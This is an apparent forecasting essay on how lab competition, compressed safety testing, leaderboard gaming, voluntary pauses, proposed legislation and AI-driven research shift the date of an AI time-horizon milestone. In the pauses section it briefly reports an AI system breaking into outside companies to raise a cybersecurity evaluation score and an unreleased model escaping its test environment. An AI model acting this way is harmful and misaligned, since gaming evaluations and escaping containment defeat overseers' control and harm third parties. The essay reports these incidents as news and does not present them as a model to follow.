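| 14 March 2023 to 24 February 2025 | 6 | 119 days |
| 24 February 2025 to 28 May 2026 | 7 | 65 days |
| 28 May to 9 November 2026 | At least 4 | 41 days or less |

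OpenAI's gaps between releases shortened similarly. Leaving out smaller and specialized models, they averaged 153 days from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, and 74 days from o3 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Google's gaps have been less regular: 238 days from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, then 93 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 223 to Gemini 4 Argon and 28 to Gemini 4 Carbon.

Progress did not necessarily speed up by the same factor as releases. Suppose that Anthropic's time horizons had doubled every 131 days throughout. A release every 119 days would then have a horizon 88% longer than the last one, and a release every 41 days would have a horizon 24% longer. Each release would add less, but the pace of progress would be the same. Naming also makes progress seem faster. In June 2023 OpenAI updated GPT-4 and identified the new version only by its date, but today a change of that size might get its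 own number.

More frequent releases bring a milestone forward slightly. If a laboratory's internal systems improve steadily, the first release to pass a given threshold comes, on average, half the interval between releases after the internal systems pass it. Shortening that interval from 119 days to 41 therefore brings the milestone forward by about 39 days. This is a one-time gain that doesn't shorten the time between later milestones.

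### Less time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after what it described as six months of work to make it safer. Its later models got much less time. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its newest models only days, and that people involved blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. METR had three weeks to test o3 before its release.

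OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is partly convincing, because a computer can run in hours a test that once took people weeks, and a small update needs less checking than a new kind of model. OpenAI also spent part of GPT-4's six months improving the model, not only testing it. But some problems take time to find however fast the tests run. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

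For a forecast, shortening the delay between training and release saves more time than frequent releases do, but this saving also happens only once. Cutting the delay from seven months to one makes every later release six months earlier. During the cut, capability plotted by release date rises faster than capability inside the laboratories. Afterward the two rise at the same rate again, and there is little delay left to cut.

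### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI has said in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

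In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the original commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever other companies did. It promised instead to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

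These clauses are better evidence than a code red because the companies wrote them for the public and had time to choose the words. They show that two leading laboratories expect a rival's behavior to affect their own safeguards, but not how much time a weaker safeguard would save. OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival has released, which outsiders can partly check. Anthropic's depends on its own view of who is ahead. The leader on public indexes changes every few months, so Anthropic could often conclude in good faith that it was not leading.

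### How a race could slow progress

Rivals also waste effort. Several laboratories train similar models, repeat each other's failed experiments and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited "the competitive landscape" as one reason for withholding the model's size, training compute and methods. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some important papers for six months.

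The most encouraging result from drug discovery, that companies learned from each other's successes, applies less strongly to AI because AI laboratories publish less. Drug companies patented their successes, which meant publishing them. A released AI model still shows rivals what is possible, but almost nobody announces failures, so five laboratories can each use a month's compute on the same bad idea.

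Rivalry divides compute among laboratories, and the resulting delay can be roughly estimated. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, using five times as much compute for a training run multiplies the resulting AI's time horizon by 5^0.454, or about 2.1. If time horizons double every 131 days, five equal laboratories that pooled their chips for one run would therefore gain about four and a half months. Pooling their experiments as well would eventually raise the gain to about nine months.

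But the merged laboratory would have only one attempt instead of five. Under the earlier assumptions, the first of five equal laboratories arrives five to seven months before a typical one, and the merger would lose that lead. The merger's gain and loss are about the same size, so this calculation doesn't show whether dividing the industry's chips speeds up the frontier or slows it down. It also assumes a fixed number of chips. A company without competitors might have bought far fewer, and investors might not have paid for more. That seems to me the strongest reason to think the race has sped up AI on balance, though it rests on an argument about what investors would have done rather than a measurement.

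### No frontier without a race

Measuring the effect of rivalry would require comparing today's AI industry with one that had the same technology and money but no race. Hill and Stein could approximate this comparison because structural biology had scientists who did the same work without competing to publish. AI has no equivalent group. Universities and government laboratories face less commercial pressure, but they don't have enough compute to train a frontier model, so their slower progress is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

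Comparing different years doesn't separate the effect of competition from other causes. Since GPT-4's long spell in first place, the lead has changed hands much more often, releases have become more frequent, and time horizons have grown faster. Competition could explain these changes, but so could reasoning training and more chips, which arrived over the same period. These may also have caused some of the competition, since a new training method gives laboratories that are behind a chance to catch up.

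The evidence that rivalry affects release dates is therefore much better than the evidence that it affects underlying progress. This matters for the working-month milestone because a system counts from the day its developer announces it. If a rival's success led a laboratory to announce such a system two months early, the milestone could move from August to June 2027 without any change in how fast AI was improving.

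## How rivalry changes what laboratories build

Competition also affects which abilities laboratories try to improve. They gain most from improving abilities that customers can compare and will pay for, so measured progress in those abilities can be much faster than in others.

### Tuning models for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores by assuming that each model i has a strength π_i and beats model j with probability

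π_i / (π_i + π_j)

In early 2025 a high Arena score was valuable publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that Arena let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if no variant is better than the others. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can explain the whole gap. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Real variants differ, so a company has a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of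 a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The Llama 4 model that reached second place in the Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

Companies can also train on the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and had another AI judge each copy's answers against a Llama model's.

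| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a general exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the model had become far more capable. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, so they had an interest in the result. But publishing the best of many scores is a statistical problem regardless of who points it out.

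These practices distort a benchmark trend mainly when they are changing. If every laboratory always published the best of 27 scores, all the scores would be too high by a similar amount and the slope would be about right. The slope is too steep while the practice is spreading, or while laboratories train harder for the test each year. An index that combines many benchmarks protects against laboratories targeting one test, but not against them targeting all the popular ones.

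### Coding and other checkable work

AI coding has become a very large market. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and more than $14 billion in June. That was a little over a fifth of Anthropic's total, which reached about $65 billion by the end of July. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies received 70% of business spending on AI coding.

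The revenue alone doesn't show that rivalry caused the focus on coding, because a monopolist would also have pursued a market this profitable. But rivalry does make neglecting coding riskier. By November OpenAI was promoting Codex, its own coding agent, as it competed with Anthropic for business customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). Coding agents can also speed up AI research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing as claiming that the company would lose to rivals without AI that improves AI.

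Coding also suits the technology. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) points out that programmers have clear tasks, existing code and test results, so they can tell more easily than most office workers whether an AI has finished the job. The same tests can supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. This is good evidence of a gap, but one round of tests cannot show that the gap is growing.

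Todd (2026) replies in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, though research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. One of Todd's examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments. But anything with a benchmark is at least partly checkable, so such examples are weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to grade.

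Todd's estimate is close to Naam's, although Naam's looks much gloomier. Naam puts benchmark horizons at 33 times those for staff work at OpenAI and 41 times those for staff work at Google. If horizons double every 131 days, these gaps equal 22 and 23 months of progress. The comparison is loose, because some of the staff's work is easy to check, but it suggests that Todd and Naam disagree mainly about growth rates. Horizons on messy work will reach today's benchmark level in about two years if they double as fast as benchmark horizons. If they take twice as long to double, they will need nearly four years, and the gap will have widened by then.

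Forecasters can use METR's trend without adjustment to predict the working-month milestone, because METR mostly tests the skills that laboratories are targeting. For AI's effect on office work in general, they should assume slower progress or a later start.

The targets may broaden as growth in coding slows. According to tracking data cited by DoNews, Claude Code's revenue grew only 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August from the previous four weeks. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex users and were growing in number more than three times as fast as developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, found that users were also setting harder tasks. The share of individual users who had requested at least one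 task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. This figure counts requests whether or not Codex completed them.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Researchers copy successful methods quickly. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI papers popular on a sharing site. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the papers on reinforcement learning mentioned training from human feedback. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, a method from DeepSeek that suits tasks with checkable answers.

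The evidence is less clear on whether research as a whole has become less varied. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) sorted AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly they were spread and how different the topics were. On two of its three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017. Research involving companies covered a narrower range than academic research and had more influence. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) used 494,311 conference and journal papers published between 1990 and 2021, and found that inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and rose afterward. The two studies disagree about the years from 2012 to 2017, perhaps because preprints and published papers cover different work.

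More recent data mostly suggest that AI research is narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers and found that computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while physics and mathematics papers did not. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The study covers all of computer science, so some of the change may come from AI's growing share of the field rather than from narrowing within AI research.

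Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found that fewer than 340 papers a year at five leading AI conferences had a language-model keyword through 2022. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 did, or 19%. Older subjects such as machine translation lost share without disappearing. However, *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that seven of the ten fastest-growing topics between 2019 and 2024 were in computer vision, so language models weren't the only area attracting researchers.

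Du and colleagues conclude the opposite, that AI research is broadening. The variety of topics in their data held steady at an entropy of about 7.9 bits, equivalent to around 240 equally common topics. But an AI wrote the topic labels in its own words, so two names for the same subject could count as two topics. Once Du and colleagues merged similar labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers.

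Published AI research has probably narrowed since the mid-2010s, and competition for benchmark scores may be one cause. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that when prestigious publications require record accuracy, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". But even without competition, researchers would gather around a method that worked well. None of these studies can measure what the leading laboratories do in secret.

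If the laboratories have converged too, forecasters should treat their results as more strongly correlated.

### Cheaper models and open ones

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *What AI slowdown?* that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5 and, by Anthropic's account, matched the performance of the company's flagship, Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and charged developers half the promotional price of GPT-5.6. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial technology company Ramp, told Forlini and Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from AI.

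A price war could slow frontier progress by shrinking the revenue that pays for larger training runs. It could also speed progress if prices fall because models need fewer chips. If a company cuts its price by 40% because each request needs 40% less chip time, the same chips can handle two-thirds more requests, or the company can move some of them to research. A price cut that only reduces the company's margin frees no chips.

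Cheap models and frontier models also overlap. Forlini and Nolan say the September releases were not frontier models, yet Opus 5.5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index that day. The best model on a public chart may therefore be the best one a company can afford to sell widely, rather than the most capable one it could build.

Some of the price pressure comes from open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) so that anyone can run the models. A laboratory that is behind has good reason to do this, because it can attract developers who wouldn't pay for a second-best model and make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices.

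Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. One laboratory makes an advance, and the others work out how it was done and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend. The leading model has also usually improved by the time open models match the first closed model of an era, so they can still be behind.

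How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what is measured. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a closed system reaches the working-month milestone in August 2027 and these gaps persist, an open-weight system will follow between November 2027 and March 2028.

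### Systems that laboratories keep to themselves

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Rivalry gives laboratories reasons to hold back a strong system. Competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and the chips needed to serve it to customers could be used for research instead. But rivalry also gives laboratories a reason to release sooner, to win customers, so it can lengthen or shorten the delay before release.

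If time horizons double every 131 days, a system six months ahead of the public frontier would have a time horizon 2.6 times as long. When METR's public figure was about 40 hours, such a system would have had a time horizon of roughly 105 hours.

Progress looks slower than it is when the delay before release grows, just as it looks faster when the delay shrinks. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that year, and a true doubling time of 131 days looks like 197. Outsiders could not tell this from a real slowdown unless someone measured the unreleased systems, as METR did at Anthropic.

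This error doesn't cancel the one from targeted benchmarks, because a forecaster can overestimate how broadly capable AI is while underestimating how good the best coding system already is.

### Competition can also pay for different bets

Rivalry can encourage variety too, because when many laboratories use the same method, each has only a small chance of being first. Suppose five laboratories use a method that has a 50% chance of producing a breakthrough, and they all succeed or fail together. If they are equally likely to be first when the method works, each therefore starts with a 10% chance of being first.

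Now one of them switches to an unrelated method with only a 20% chance of working. There is a 10% chance that its method works and the usual one fails, in which case it wins. If both work, it has a one-in-five chance of being first, which adds 2 percentage points. Its chance of winning rises to 12%, and the chance that anyone succeeds rises from 50% to 60%.

Investors do finance such bets. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $1 billion in September 2024 without a product. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company working on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

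The argument is weaker for methods that take many years to produce benefits. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which racing firms choose research with the earliest benefits over alternatives with larger long-term benefits. Fast copying also reduces the reward for trying unusual methods, since a laboratory whose method works may keep its advantage for only a few months.

Forecasters have little warning of which unusual bet will succeed. Khanbayov and Kurban searched publication data for early signs that a research topic was about to surge. Of the topics their method flagged, 27% surged, twice the base rate of 13.5%, and it caught 63% of all surges. Its list for 2026 to 2028 includes world models, but on that record about three in four of the topics it flags will not surge.

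## Allowing for deliberate slowdowns

The August 2027 date for the working-month milestone assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That assumption became less reliable in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training. To allow for slowdowns, a forecaster can list those that might come before the milestone, estimate how likely each one is and how much it would delay the frontier, and combine the results.

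### From a slowdown's length to its delay

A slowdown usually costs less time than it lasts, because some work goes on. Suppose it lasts L months and progress continues at a fraction s of its usual speed. The delay is

L · (1 − s)

so six months at half speed cost three months. This holds if the slowdown ends before the milestone arrives. If only R months of normal progress were left at the start, and R is less than L · s, the milestone arrives during the slowdown and the delay is

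R · (1/s − 1)

With two months of progress left, half speed costs two months, however long the slowdown goes on afterward.

The value of s depends on what developers give up. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a rule that limited compute to doubling each year instead of quadrupling would eventually make s one half. If companies stopped all training and research, s would be zero.

A slowdown should change the forecast only if it delays the frontier, since a rival may still reach the milestone on time when one company pauses. In Gan's model, a single laboratory that cuts its research share to 10% delays the frontier by only about two weeks. METR's trend also covers months in which companies paused, so a forecaster should add time only for slowdowns larger or more frequent than those.

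### Pauses and promises in 2026

In July 2026 an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The release is weak evidence that the pause set OpenAI back only a little, because OpenAI had probably finished most of that model's training already.

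In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government for help because, it said, each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people best placed to order a slowdown cited competition as the obstacle. Critics replied that the companies could stop the work themselves and that the signatories were naive about China (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026).

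Both companies' leaders went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability, though he expected progress to keep seeming fast. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that at a staff meeting Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also said a shift toward safety would have drawbacks worth accepting.

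The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
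2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these terms limits how fast a company may train models or how capable they may become, and the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Audits might delay an occasional model, but the accord gives forecasters little reason to change their predicted dates.

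On 30 November, Anthropic announced a more concrete step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He could extend it if Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

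Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause does not necessarily affect the working-month milestone, which also counts systems available only to selected customers.

### Six weeks of waiting, two or three days lost

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) attributes this mainly to Anthropic delaying a pretraining run without stopping its research and development.

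A new model depends on both compute and methods. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving methods with the models they already have, and they can run experiments on the chips reserved for pretraining. When the run starts in January, it will benefit from what they learned. The model will arrive later than planned, but the lab's progress on methods will be set back by less than six weeks.

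The lasting loss comes from AI's role in research. If the next model would have made Anthropic's researchers faster, a six-week delay means six more weeks of work with the older, slower assistant. A simple calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how small this loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Working without it means going at 1/1.06, or about 94%, of the speed that would have been possible, and the delay is

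42 days · (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ 2.4 days

If the new model made research 25% faster, the loss would be 8.4 days. The loss therefore depends on how much better each model is at research than the last, and a delay of the same length would set research back further when models were improving research rapidly.

Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. It also covers only the pretraining delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That would slow capabilities research, so it could cause a longer delay than the postponed run.

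Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead in released products but a small loss to the research that determines when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The working-month milestone depends on the release date. If the postponed model would have been the first to reach 167 hours, the milestone could slip by the full six weeks. Anthropic's chance of leading in August 2027 is between 34% and 60%, so the average slip from a six-week delay is at most 14 to 25 days. It would be less if a rival or another Anthropic model reached 167 hours during the delay.

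### Waiting before using a new model for research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a legal speed limit. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would be barred from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Lifland expects the 14-day waiting period to cause more delay than the six-week pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps it up. The pretraining delay happens once, while the waiting period recurs with every new model, and each wait slows the research that leads to the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone than Lifland's two.

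| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row cover the full 60-to-90-day range. He also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delays stay modest because researchers can keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same model.

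The statistician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Whether 14 days is too short for safety depends on how close the danger is, but the modeling supports his view that the change is small.

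### Capability limits and bills

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and that laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

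Such limits require a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

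OpenAI's perplexity figures have recently diverged from the capability indexes, which supports Kaplan's first objection. A limit on perplexity could take effect much earlier or later than a limit on time horizons. Until laboratories agree on what to measure and where to set the limit, a forecaster cannot say which milestones the proposal would delay.

Congress could impose limits by law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant to speed because it would let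 the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in November. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Democrats will then control both houses, which may help such bills pass. But Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and could veto the bills.

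Some proposals would slow development only under certain conditions. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into safety or into applying existing AI. To forecast the effect of such a rule, we would need to estimate when a company would cross the threshold and how much the rule would slow it afterward.

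### Can a voluntary slowdown last?

The case against expecting deliberate slowdowns is that a company that holds back bears the losses while its rivals benefit. A report summarized by Fudan University concluded that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety goals, so it recommended a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back training unilaterally, but only briefly, and a laboratory short of chips can offset some of the loss by using the freed chips to serve customers.

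Supporters of voluntary restraint argue that it spreads from one company to others. Amodei says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of it, and those companies become more interested in the practice. This is an insider's observation, and he gives no figures. The effect also seems more likely for practices that require little sacrifice than for giving up months of progress. A stronger reason for optimism is that the leaders of two rival companies now publicly support pacing, so each has some reason to expect the other to cooperate.

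Cooperation can last only if each company can check on the others. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check whether it keeps to its waiting period, and the accord's outside auditors could do the same at other companies if their job included measuring speed.

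China limits how long an American slowdown can last. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, they would close that gap in 6 to 12 months if American companies stopped completely, or in 12 to 24 months if American companies slowed to half speed. Either way, the slowdown would delay the world's frontier by at most 6 to 12 months. The limit may be somewhat higher, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would probably slow down too.

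Amodei concludes that the United States should slow down but not stop. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, which requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). So far the United States and China have only set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

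### A worked example

The next table applies this to the working-month milestone, using illustrative probabilities and delays. Each row gives the largest slowdown that affects the frontier before the milestone, so the rows are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 100%. The last column assumes that, without a slowdown, the expected date is mid-August 2027, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of four months. On the 131-day trend, four months corresponds to an error of about a factor of 1.9 in the time horizon.

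| Largest slowdown | Probability | Delay | Chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond those already in the trend | 50% | None | 87% |
| One company holds back the system that would have been first | 30% | 1 month | 81% |
| Leading American companies go at half speed for six months | 12% | 3 months | 65% |
| A US law or order cuts progress to a quarter speed for a year | 6% | 9 months | 13% |
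| The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown lasting years | 2% | 3 years | 0% |

Multiplying each probability by the chance in the last column and adding the results gives 76%, compared with 87% if nobody slows down. The median date moves about five weeks later, to late September 2027. The date by which the milestone is 90% likely moves more, by eleven weeks, from late January to early April 2028, because the unlikely slowdowns are also the longest.

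The 30% in the second row is high because Anthropic has already postponed a run and may well be leading next August. The 12% reflects the gap between what chief executives say they support and what they have agreed to. Most of the 6% is for an emergency order after a serious incident, since a new law would probably take effect too late.

Readers who disagree with these probabilities can change them. Doubling the chance that one company holds back its system, and lowering the first row to match, reduces the overall figure only from 76% to 75%. Raising the chance of a law or order from 6% to 20%, again lowering the first row to match, reduces it to 66%. Limited time for researching slowdowns is therefore better spent on governments.

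Slowdowns matter more for later milestones because there is more time for one to start. The last two rows give an 8% chance of government action within about eight months. If the hazard rate stayed constant, the chance would rise to about 38% by the end of 2030. The rate may well change, since another breach like the one in July could make governments much more willing to act.

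## Allowing for AI that does AI research

Although a deliberate slowdown would delay the working-month milestone, AI that does AI research could bring it forward. For most of the period METR's trend covers, people did nearly all the research, so laboratories could add research labor only as fast as they could hire. AI systems now do part of this work, and they do more of it as they improve. A line fitted to the earlier years would therefore predict dates that are too late. The size of the error depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research and how much of that speedup is already in the recent data.

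### How the loop speeds up or fades

Better AI does more research, which speeds up algorithmic progress, which produces better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this loop with the equation

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is the research that people and AI do together, and δ sets the scale. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. For example, laboratories have already removed duplicated text from their training data, and they can benefit from that only once.

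AI's contribution to R depends on its capability, which determines the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which determines how much of that work each chip produces. Tadepalli shows that if the numbers of chips and people stay fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

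Each of the two has a return, which is roughly how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. For capability, the return counts doublings of the most research that people could do with unlimited AI help. In the long run, growth depends on the smaller return, r. Each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, then multiplies the growth rate of technology by 2^(r − 1), so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

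From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, each doubling of research would make progress 5% faster. At 2.52, progress would become nearly three times as fast, and at 0.45 it would slow by about a third. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, so the historical record suggests about even odds that it would do so in practice.

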